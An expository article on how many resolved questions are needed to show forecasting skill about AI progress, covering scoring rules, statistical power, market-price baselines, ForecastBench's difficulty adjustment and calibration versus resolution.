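# How Many Resolved Questions Show Forecasting Skill on AI Progress: Effective Sample Size, Statistical Power and Baselines

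## What a forecasting record is asked to show

A forecasting record lists the probabilities someone gave to future events, along with what then happened. Meteorologists worked out how to score such records in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers later applied the same scores to politics, through tournaments in which many people answer the same questions, and in the last few years to AI progress. Most people who consult a record want to decide whose judgement to rely on next, and they treat a good score on old questions as evidence of how someone will do on new ones.

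Suppose a foundation wants an adviser on AI and has two candidates, a human analyst (A) and a language model (B). In January both give probabilities on 40 questions about the year ahead. Will the best score on a certain benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, pass 80%? Will a certain company double its revenue? Will a certain laboratory release its next model by June? A year later all 40 questions are resolved, meaning that their outcomes are known and the forecasts can be scored. A does better, with an average penalty of 0.18 per question against 0.20 for B. These scores alone give the foundation only weak grounds for hiring A.

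Real forecasting contests can be much shorter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people answered eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, one on company revenues and one on public concern. One question had no usable outcome because OpenAI dropped the risk category. The organisers still published a leaderboard, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

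Quick questions like these appeal to people because strategic advice is hard to check directly. If a government follows one adviser and delays a treaty, nobody sees what signing it would have brought. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) shows that when a decision-maker and a rival adviser both simply act on their best judgement, the visible decisions, recommendations and results can follow the same pattern whichever of them knows more, so no amount of data would tell an observer who does. If both must also forecast the consequences of the action actually taken, the better informed one will have the lower squared error in the long run. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) likewise observes that forecasting, policy and strategy usually have weaker feedback than building technology, and argues that a longer record of AI systems on real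 questions would help people evaluate them. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify its most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. This requires the extra assumption that accuracy carries over to those topics. Babichenko's result concerns forecasts about the decision at issue, and a record on revenues and benchmark scores is only a stand-in for those.

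### Scoring a probability

Scoring 40 probabilities by counting how often each adviser leaned to the correct side of 50% throws away most of the information, because 51% and 99% count the same. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls this "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If A gave 70% to a model release by June and the laboratory releases the model in time, A scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, A scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for a whole record is the average over its questions, and lower is better. Some tournaments double the figure. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov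 and Himmelstein, 2023) describes this version, in which scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Anyone comparing published scores therefore needs to know which version each one uses.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, A's 70% earns log 0.7 = −0.36 if the release comes in time and log 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0. (Many authors flip the sign and treat the result as a penalty.) A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise the total. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) describes this happening in the football prediction contests of the mathematics department at York, which moved from Brier to log scores after 2014. Some players put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished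 on minus infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. ("Expected" here means the average over many repetitions.) For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let *p* be the adviser's real belief and *q* the probability the adviser states. The event happens with probability *p*, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

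$$= p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The adviser's forecast doesn't affect the term *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is a square, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. An adviser who believes 70% and says 70% expects to score 0.21, and saying 90% to sound decisive worsens that to 0.25. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives an example of a flawed rule, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher is better. Under that rule, an adviser who believes 70% does better by exaggerating, since saying 70% earns 0.58 on average and saying 100% earns 0.70.

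The choice among proper scoring rules can matter. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose that each event in a long run has a 5% chance, and that one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 10%. The 1% forecaster wins on the Brier score, with an expected loss per question 0.0016 above that of a 5% forecast, compared with 0.0025 for the other. The 10% forecaster wins comfortably on the log score, which heavily penalizes a forecast of 1% when the event happens. For rare, drastic developments in AI, the choice of rule can therefore change who ranks as the better forecaster. For probabilities nearer 50%, the two rules mostly give the same ranking.

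The proof covers an adviser who wants a low expected score, but the foundation is offering a job to whoever comes first. MacKay notes that a winner-takes-all prize gives a player in second or third place a reason to replace their real probabilities with bolder ones, since only a lucky gamble can lift them to the top. In the first York contest, in 2010, MacKay was leading with a few games left and switched to more cautious numbers to protect the lead. Collecting every forecast in advance prevents such late changes, but it doesn't entirely remove the temptation to misreport. Aldous mentions that for a contestant who cares only about winning, the best strategy under the usual scoring involves untruthful forecasts.

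### The part of a score that is chance

In the two lines above, *p* stood for a belief. Here it stands for the true chance of the event, which nobody ever learns. The same algebra shows that only a small part of a score comes from ability. The term *p*(1 − *p*), which Aldous calls irreducible randomness, is the same for everyone who answers the question. Being wrong by 10 percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected score. Typical scores are around 0.2, and a single outcome can move them by far more than 0.01.

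MacKay works through an example in which every event is a fair coin flip. A forecaster who knows this says 50% every time and scores exactly 0.25. A second forecaster is always off by 10 points, saying 60% or 40%, and scores 0.16 when the favoured outcome happens and 0.36 when it does not. The second forecaster's expected score is 0.26, which is worse. Over 40 questions, however, the second forecaster gets the better score by chance about 21% of the time, when at least 23 of the favoured outcomes happen, and the two tie another 10% of the time. By MacKay's calculation, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and about 2% after 400.

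The problem grows with more contestants, because the winner is then the luckiest of many. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The best forecasters never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. This happens because the top forecasters all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while the forecasts of those a little worse are more scattered, and a few of them happen to err in the direction the outcomes took. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better contestants won more often, though still less reliably than one might guess. The model treats contestants' errors as independent, which Aldous acknowledges is unrealistic, since people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. The exact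 ranks therefore shouldn't be applied to a real leaderboard, but the warning that the winner may not be the best forecaster still applies.

### Standard error, significance and power

Statisticians have standard tools for deciding whether a gap is more than chance, and a coin toss is the easiest illustration. Somebody suspects that a coin favours heads and tosses it 40 times. A fair coin gives 20 heads on average, but the count typically differs from 20 by about 3, which is about 8 percentage points in the share of heads. This typical error in an average is called its standard error. For *n* independent observations, each with standard deviation *s* (the usual measure of spread), it equals *s*/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

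Next the tester has to decide how many heads would count as showing a bias. A fair coin produces a false alarm 4% of the time with a threshold of 26 and nearly 8% of the time with a threshold of 25. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept. By convention it is 5%, so the threshold here has to be 26.

Now suppose the coin is loaded and lands heads 60% of the time. It gives at least 26 heads in 40 tosses only 32% of the time. This percentage is the test's power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. A tester who gets 24 heads would be wrong to conclude that the coin is fair, because the loaded coin averages 24. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes about 155 tosses. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, 80% power takes more than 600.

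The foundation can treat its two advisers in the same way. On each question it subtracts A's Brier score from B's, so a positive difference means A did better. The average difference over the 40 questions is 0.02. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible for two advisers whose probabilities often lie 20 points apart. The standard error is then 0.2/√40, or about 0.032, which is larger than A's lead. If the advisers were equally good, A would still lead by at least 0.02 about a quarter of the time.

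### Skill and luck

Atanasov and Himmelstein define forecasting skill as a tendency towards consistently strong relative performance, and they ask for many questions because that reduces the role of luck. Skill is measured against a baseline, which may be a rival, a crowd or a market. An adviser has skill if they have an edge, an expected score advantage per question over the baseline, that would persist on new questions of the same sort. Luck is whatever else contributed to the observed lead, and the foundation sees only the sum of the two. MacKay won the 2010 contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 per match over a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that the winner had probably been lucky.

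Skill is hard to separate from luck partly because competent forecasters differ only slightly, and small differences take many questions to detect. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation that compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with noisier ones. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in ability, a standard test at the 5% level detected the difference less than half the time. The foundation had only 40 questions, and few real advisers will be compared with a perfect forecaster.

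The simulation also assumed that the questions were independent, but most AI questions aren't. Suppose A is more bullish than B and gives higher probabilities to fast progress on all 40 questions. If one new training method then raises scores on every benchmark, and revenues rise as a result, A beats B on many questions for having been right about one thing. A may have foreseen the new method or may just be bullish every year, and the foundation can't tell which from 40 outcomes that share a cause. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. When outcomes are correlated in this way, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, is smaller than the number of questions on the list.

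## Scoring against a crowd or a market

The foundation's two advisers at least answered the same 40 questions. When forecasters answer different questions, Brier scores can rank them in the wrong order, because more uncertain events produce worse scores whoever forecasts them. Suppose A forecast events with a 60% chance and missed the true chance by 5 percentage points each time, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05² = 0.2425. B forecast events with a 10% chance and put them all at 30%, for an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2² = 0.13. B's errors are four times as large as A's, yet B's score is much better (lower). *An IRT forecasting model*, which applies methods from educational testing to forecasting, notes more generally that an average Brier score can make someone look more or less expert depending on the events they chose.

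Something similar happens in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for language models. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments, answered some of these questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates from the benchmark's public data that they scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, while the price scored 0.100 on the same questions (lower is better). Across the benchmark's whole pool of market questions, the price scored about 0.077, so comparing the superforecasters with that figure would make them seem worse than the price.

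### Relative scores

A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline on the questions the adviser answered. Several scores use such a baseline, and an example with four questions shows how they differ. In this example, a third forecaster, C, always copies the market price.

| Question | Price (and C) | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score passes 80% | 60% | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| Company doubles its revenue | 30% | 20% | 40% | No |
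| Laboratory releases a model by June | 50% | 60% | 40% | No |
| Rival releases a model by December | 80% | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| **Brier score** | 0.135 | 0.1125 | 0.165 | |

Let *p* be the adviser's probability, *b* the baseline's, and *x* the outcome, 1 or 0. The score difference on one question is

$$(b-x)^2-(p-x)^2.$$

On the first question, A gains 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12. A's average gain over the four questions, 0.135 − 0.1125 = +0.0225, is an estimate of A's edge.

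Meteorologists traditionally use a ratio, the Brier skill score:

$$1-\frac{\text{adviser's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}.$$

Their usual baseline is climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. Against the market price, A's skill score is 1 − 0.1125/0.135 = 0.17, so A's average squared error was 17% smaller than the price's. The ratio is easy to read but unreliable on short records, because a lucky run by the baseline can make the denominator tiny. If the price scores 0.02 and an adviser 0.05, the skill score is −1.5, while the difference is only −0.03. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses differences for this reason.

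Metaculus builds its relative scores on the log score. Its peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

$$100\times\left(\ln p-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the *pᵢ* are the probabilities the *N* other forecasters gave it. The peer scores on a question always add to zero. A averages +11.5 over the four questions, B −11.1 and C −0.4.

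C scores near zero only because A and B lie on either side of the price. A crowd median is usually more accurate than most of the people in it. Metaculus reports an average peer score of 12.9 for its Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. An adviser who averages +10 on Metaculus has beaten the typical participant but would probably have done better by copying the crowd. Peer scores also depend on who else takes part, so +10 against strong forecasters shows more skill than +10 against weak ones.

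The head-to-head score is a peer score with two participants, calculated on the questions that both answered. A's is +7.9 against C and +15.1 against B. Metaculus uses it to compare a team of bots with its professional forecasters, and in spring 2026 it reported an average of −1.25 for the bots over 99 shared questions. Restricting the score to shared questions can change a forecaster's rank a lot. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* describes a bot that ranked 40th among the bots but first in head-to-head scores against the professionals. The bot had lost 383 points on a question the professionals hadn't answered, because it gave a song a 1% chance of winning an award that the song then won. Metaculus attributes such gaps between the two rankings mainly to noise.

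Metaculus also has a potentially confusing "Baseline score", which compares a forecaster with an even split between the possible outcomes (50% on a yes-or-no question). It doesn't adjust for question difficulty, so anyone can beat 50% on a list of near certainties.

| Score | A | B | C (copies the price) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1125 | 0.165 | 0.135 | Lower |
| Score difference | +0.0225 | −0.030 | 0 | Higher |
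| Brier skill score | +0.17 | −0.22 | 0 | Higher |
| Peer score | +11.5 | −11.1 | −0.4 | Higher |
| Head-to-head against C | +7.9 | −7.2 | 0 | Higher |
| ForecastBench, adjusted for difficulty | −0.0225 | +0.030 | 0 | Lower |

A ranks first on every line. Ranking by score difference must give the same order as ranking by Brier score, because subtracting the price's score takes the same amount off everyone who answered the same questions. Vaticinus Research found identical rankings in all 25 rounds of ForecastBench it checked. A market price therefore doesn't help the foundation choose between A and B on their shared 40 questions, but it does show whether either of them is better than a number anyone can look up, and it makes records from different question sets easier to compare.

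### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) could at first rank models by plain Brier scores because every model had to answer every question. This stopped working as newer models answered newer questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the replacement, a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

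For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the price's own squared error. The adjusted score is the adviser's squared error minus the price's, which is the score difference with its sign reversed. The other half of the benchmark consists of questions generated from datasets, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, and these have no market price. There the benchmark estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each squared error as a sum:

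$$\text{squared error}=\text{forecaster effect}+\text{question effect}+\text{noise}$$

Suppose A and B share no questions, but a third model answered both sets and scored 0.10 on A's and 0.20 on B's. The model then takes B's questions to be 0.10 harder. If A scored 0.12 and B 0.19, A did 0.02 worse than the third model and B 0.01 better, so B ranks higher despite the worse raw score. This works only if the third model was equally good on both sets. Across years the link can run through a whole chain of models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so that the comparison between them was entirely extrapolated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection. (Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters.)

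The leaderboard now shows the result as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so constant forecasts of 50% score 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The post called the index strictly proper, but on a single question it equals the probability given to the correct outcome, and scoring by that probability rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error after a reader pointed it out. The error doesn't affect the ranking, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

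For market questions, the benchmark adds the average difficulty of the pool to the adjusted score before converting it to an index. That average was about 0.077 in August 2026, by Dominus's calculation. A's adjusted score of −0.0225 would become 0.0544, which gives an index of 76.7%, compared with 72.3% for someone who matched the price. The index therefore changes whenever the pool does. The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score stayed the same.

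The adjustment seems to help a good deal. Dominus cites simulations by the institute in which rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment favors forecasters whose questions were hard. In the ForecastBench data, when the price's squared error is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher, so subtracting the full 0.10 overcorrects. This makes little difference for the superforecasters, whose lead over the price went from 0.0173 to 0.0179 when Dominus corrected for their mix of questions.

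### Why pairing removes noise

Comparing two forecasters question by question, known as pairing, also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the market price of an event is 90% and forecaster A says 95%. If the event happens, A scores 0.0025 and the price scores 0.01. If it doesn't, A scores 0.9025 and the price scores 0.81. The unlikely outcome adds 0.9 to A's score, which would hide any sign of skill in that score alone, but it also adds 0.8 to the price's score. The price's score minus A's therefore changes by only 0.1, from 0.0075 to −0.0925.

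If the true chance is 90%, the standard deviation is 0.27 for A's raw score and 0.03 for the difference. Estimating the raw score as precisely as the difference would therefore take 81 times as many questions.

Pairing removes less noise when the two forecasts are far apart, because the noise that remains is proportional to the departure, the distance between the adviser's probability and the baseline's. A price of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the difference between its score and A's is exactly as noisy as A's score alone.

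### Better resolution or better calibration

A positive edge can come from two different abilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of separating them in 1973, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that scores AI systems against market prices, apply it to the edge. One sorts the *N* forecasts into bins, so that forecasts near 20% go together, and so on. Bin *k* holds *nₖ* forecasts with an average probability of *p̄ₖ*, and a share *ōₖ* of its events happened. Over all questions the share is *ō*. Then

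$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

The equation is exact when all forecasts within a bin are equal. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Reliability is an error term that measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and higher is better.

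Take 100 questions of which half come true. The price puts 50 of them at 40% and 50 at 60%, and exactly those shares happen. Its score is 0.25 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.24. A divides the same questions differently, with 50 at 20% and 50 at 80%, and the shares that happen are 30% and 70%. A's score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22. Uncertainty is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\text{edge}=(\text{RES}_{\text{adviser}}-\text{RES}_{\text{baseline}})+(\text{REL}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{REL}_{\text{adviser}})$$

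A's edge of 0.02 is a gain of 0.03 in resolution minus 0.01 lost to overconfidence.

The distinction between calibration and resolution matters when choosing an adviser, because calibration is often easy to repair. The foundation could read A's 80% as 70% and A's 20% as 30%, and the edge would rise to 0.03. Language models tend to have the opposite fault. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that they hedge towards 50%, and improved their system's scores by moving its probabilities further from 50%. Adjustments like these can't add resolution, because that requires information about the individual events.

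The split is very rough on short records. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a simulation with about 350 forecasts per participant, in which one participant stated random probabilities. This participant's true resolution was zero, but its measured resolution was 0.009, which is as large as many real edges. With 40 questions spread over ten bins, chance alone would produce a resolution of about 0.056.

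### Which price, and when

The price should date from the same moment as the forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the mid-price on the prediction market Polymarket, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, at the deadline for all participants to lock in their forecasts. ForecastBench has two prices, one shown to participants with the question and another from the day their forecasts are due, ten days later. Dominus compared them on 3,175 resolved questions. The earlier price scored 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767, so a participant who simply submitted the latest price would appear to beat the price in the question by 0.0076 because of ten days of news. ForecastBench avoids this by scoring against the later price.

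The gap in information can be much wider for a language model without internet access. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 such models on market questions. A price from the end of trading would have reflected months of news that the models had never seen, so the paper also compared each model with the market price from when its training data ended. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market.

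*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a leaderboard on the platform Good Judgment Open that ranks people by their Brier score minus the crowd's, assessed daily. On a question that stays open for months, someone who makes a good forecast in January and then stops updating it falls behind a crowd that keeps reading the news, so the ranking rewards diligence as well as judgement. Metaculus offers "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set time.

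A thinly traded price is a weak baseline. If a few careless traders leave prices about 10 points from the true chances, an adviser who knows those chances shows an edge of 0.1² = 0.01, but might show none against a busy market. Foresight Arena picks the markets with the highest recent trading volume, and Douven required at least 75 traders per question. However, many questions on busy markets are nearly settled. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where even an excellent forecaster can gain very little.

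### Advisers who see the price

If an adviser copies the baseline, the difference between their scores is exactly zero on every question, however long the record. The plain Brier score does not reveal the copying. GPT-4.5 once led all language models on ForecastBench's market questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It had submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

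One response is to hide the baseline from forecasters. Metaculus conceals the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions, and it kept its professionals' forecasts from the bots. Hiding the baseline tests independent judgement, but is harder to enforce once AI systems can search the web and find a market on the same question.

The alternative is to show every forecaster the price and measure how much they improve on it. ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. By Dominus's calculation, the typical index was 51.5% without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9%, so on average these models' forecasts were worse than the price they were shown.

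An adviser that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful, because two forecasts with different errors can correct each other. If the true chance is 50%, the price 60% and the adviser's forecast 38%, the adviser is further off, but the average of the two is 49%. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, Alur and colleagues' system did slightly worse than the market, but a mixture of the two did better than the market alone. Vaticinus Research measured how much a forecast improves predictions that already use the price and found almost no improvement from standard language models. Systems that do their own research, as Alur and colleagues' does, did somewhat better, though Vaticinus Research calls this signal fragile. A foundation that plans to combine an adviser's forecasts with market prices should care about this improvement at least as much as about the adviser's edge over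 the market.

### Scores and trading profits

An adviser's profit depends not only on how well they forecast but also on how much they stake, when they buy and sell, and which market they use. Two advisers who both say 70% when the price is 60% differ from the market's score by the same amount, even if one bets ten dollars and the other ten thousand. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The models' forecasting ability can hardly explain such a gap between two exchanges.

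Profits can also make a trader without any edge look skilled. Suppose a trader buys only 97-cent contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, and each event has a 97% chance. The expected profit is zero, but the trader has a 54% chance of winning all of 20 such bets, and can make the profit as large as they like by raising the stakes. After the same run, an adviser who says 99% on each question will also have a positive score difference, but of only 0.0008 per question.

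The two measures are closer than they look. A little algebra turns the score difference into

$$2(p-b)\left(x-\frac{p+b}{2}\right).$$

This is the profit from buying 2(*p* − *b*) contracts at an average price halfway between the market's probability and the adviser's. On the first question in the table, A in effect buys 0.4 of a contract at 70 cents and makes 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. When *p* is below *b*, the adviser sells instead. Because a fixed rule sets the stake, the score difference is better than real profits for comparing judgement, but real profits are better evidence that someone can act on an edge before the price moves.

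### When the whole crowd is wrong

Scoring against a baseline corrects for the difficulty of individual questions, but not for causes that many questions share. Suppose the market put all of the foundation's 40 questions at 50%, and A, who expected faster progress, put them all at 70%. AI then advances quickly and 32 of the 40 events happen. A gains 0.16 on each of those and loses 0.24 on each of the other eight, an average of +0.08. If the questions were independent, that would be more than three standard errors above zero. But A's 40 forecasts all reflect one disagreement with the market, about the pace of AI. In a slow year with only 12 of the events, they would have averaged −0.12. Metaculus warns that treating correlated questions like these as independent can overstate the significance of a result.

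## How many questions are needed when they are independent

A's 40 bullish forecasts amounted to one bet on the pace of AI. Suppose instead that the foundation had found 40 unrelated questions, so that each outcome was independent evidence. This is the best case for judging a record, but it still usually takes hundreds of questions to show an edge of realistic size.

### The noise in a score difference

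As before, *p* is the adviser's probability, *b* the baseline's and *x* the outcome. Let *q* be the true chance of the event. Expanding the squares in the score difference gives

$$(b-x)^2-(p-x)^2=b^2-p^2+2(p-b)x.$$

The *x*² terms cancel, so the outcome enters only through the last term, and the difference can take just two values, which lie 2(*p* − *b*) apart. Take an event that the market puts at 50% and the adviser at 65%. The adviser gains 0.1275 if it happens and loses 0.1725 if it doesn't, a gap of 0.30. An outcome that is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Multiplying the outcome by 2(*p* − *b*) multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so

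$$\text{variance of the difference}=4q(1-q)(b-p)^2.$$

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove this for scores against a market price, and MacKay reaches the same formula for two rival forecasters. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, equals the departure (0.15 in the example) if the true chance is 50%. It is 92% of the departure if the true chance is 30% or 70%, and 60% of the departure if the true chance is 10% or 90%.

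Averaging the difference over the two outcomes gives the edge:

$$\text{edge}=(b-q)^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The adviser has an edge on a question when their probability is closer than the baseline's to the true probability, *q*. Nobody can observe *q*, so the edge has to be estimated from the average difference in scores over many questions. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*.

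When departures from the market price vary across questions, the variance formula should use the average of their squares. This matters for advisers who mostly agree with the market. An adviser who copies the price on half the questions and departs from it by 30 points on the rest has an average departure of 15 points, but twice the variance of one who always departs by 15.

### From noise to a number of questions

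Suppose the foundation credits an adviser with an edge only if the average difference is so high that an adviser without one would reach it 5% of the time. The average over many questions roughly follows a bell curve, which puts this threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero. To clear it 80% of the time, the adviser needs a true edge that lies another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in all. Setting the edge equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

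$$n=\left(\frac{2.487}{\text{edge}}\right)^2\times4q(1-q)(b-p)^2.$$

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. In the foundation's original comparison, A led B by 0.02 and their probabilities were often 20 points apart. If 0.02 is A's true edge over B, the foundation needs about 620 questions for an 80% chance of confirming it, more than fifteen times as many as it had. A two-sided test, which also allows for B being better, needs about 27% more questions.

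Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions are needed in Foresight Arena, where each round has about seven. They assume events near 50% and an adviser who departs from the price by 15 points, which they regard as typical. If the adviser departs from the price by *d*, and the true chance lies a distance *e* from the price in the same direction, the edge is *d*(2*e* − *d*). The last column below, which is not part of their figures, gives the *e* that each edge requires when *d* is 15 points.

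| Edge | Questions for 80% power | Rounds of seven | Average market error required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 | 9 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 | 11 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 | 14 points |
| 0.03 | 155 | 23 | 18 points |
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 | 24 points |
| 0.10 | 14 | 2 | 41 points |

The encouraging figures in the bottom rows apply only when the market is badly wrong. Even an edge of 0.02, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give for a well-calibrated agent, requires a market that is off by 14 points and an adviser who corrects the error almost exactly.

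Gaps between strong forecasters are about this size or smaller. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index, superforecasters scored 70.6% on ForecastBench and the best language models scored 67.9%. In Brier scores, that gap is about 0.017. With departures of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 500 shared questions.

Some bold claims rest on much smaller samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment with 31 questions in which the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises studies with so few questions for their limited power. At a departure of 15 points, either side would have needed an edge of 0.067 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is compatible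 with equal skill, but also with a gap several times larger than the one between superforecasters and the best models.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated 50 rounds, or 350 questions, with invented agents. Three agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, two added noise to the market price, and one guessed at random. The random guesser did worse than the market by seven standard errors. The three agents that used the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but the standard errors were about 0.0036, so none of these leads was significant.

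With an assumed departure of 15 points from the market, the formula behind the table gives about 5,800 questions to detect the best agent's lead of 0.0049. The standard error in the simulation implies only about 1,200, because these agents departed from the market by roughly 7 points. It is therefore better to plan a comparison using observed departures.

### Two hypotheses to rule out

Suppose the market misses the true chance by *d* on every question and the adviser is exactly right. Then *p* = *q*, the adviser's own error is zero, and the edge is *d*². The formula becomes

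$$n=\frac{6.18\times4q(1-q)}{d^2}.$$

With *d* = 0.1 and *q* near 50%, about 620 questions are needed to reject the hypothesis that the adviser is no better than the baseline.

It takes fewer questions to refute a stronger sceptical claim, that the baseline is right and the adviser's departures from it are noise. Under that claim, every departure takes the adviser away from the truth, so the expected score difference is −*d*². The adviser's real expected difference is +*d*², which is 2*d*² from the sceptic's prediction, compared with *d*² from zero. Doubling the distance cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of four, to about 155.

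The loaded coin illustrates the factor of four. Suppose the market puts every event at 50%, the adviser puts every event at 60%, and the adviser is right. If the adviser's departures from the market were noise, half of the events would happen. The adviser would break even with the market if 55% happened, since 55% is halfway between their forecasts. It takes about 155 tosses to tell a 60% coin from a 50% coin, and four times as many to tell it from a 55% coin, because the gap is half as wide.

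Econometricians met the same problem when comparing a simple forecasting model with a larger one that contains it. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* points out that if the simple model is right, the larger one should forecast worse, because it estimates extra parameters whose true value is zero. The paper proposes adjusting the squared errors for this noise before testing whether they differ. For probabilities, the matching adjustment adds (*p* − *b*)² to each score difference, which turns it into

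$$2(p-b)(x-b).$$

This is the profit from buying 2(*p* − *b*) contracts at the market price. (The plain score difference is the profit from buying the same contracts at a price halfway between the market's probability and the adviser's.) If the market's probabilities are right, nobody can expect to profit at its prices, so the average should be zero.

| Departure of an adviser who is exactly right | Edge | To reject "the departures are noise" | To reject "no better than the baseline" |
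|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 620 | 2,470 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 155 | 620 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 70 | 275 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 40 | 155 |

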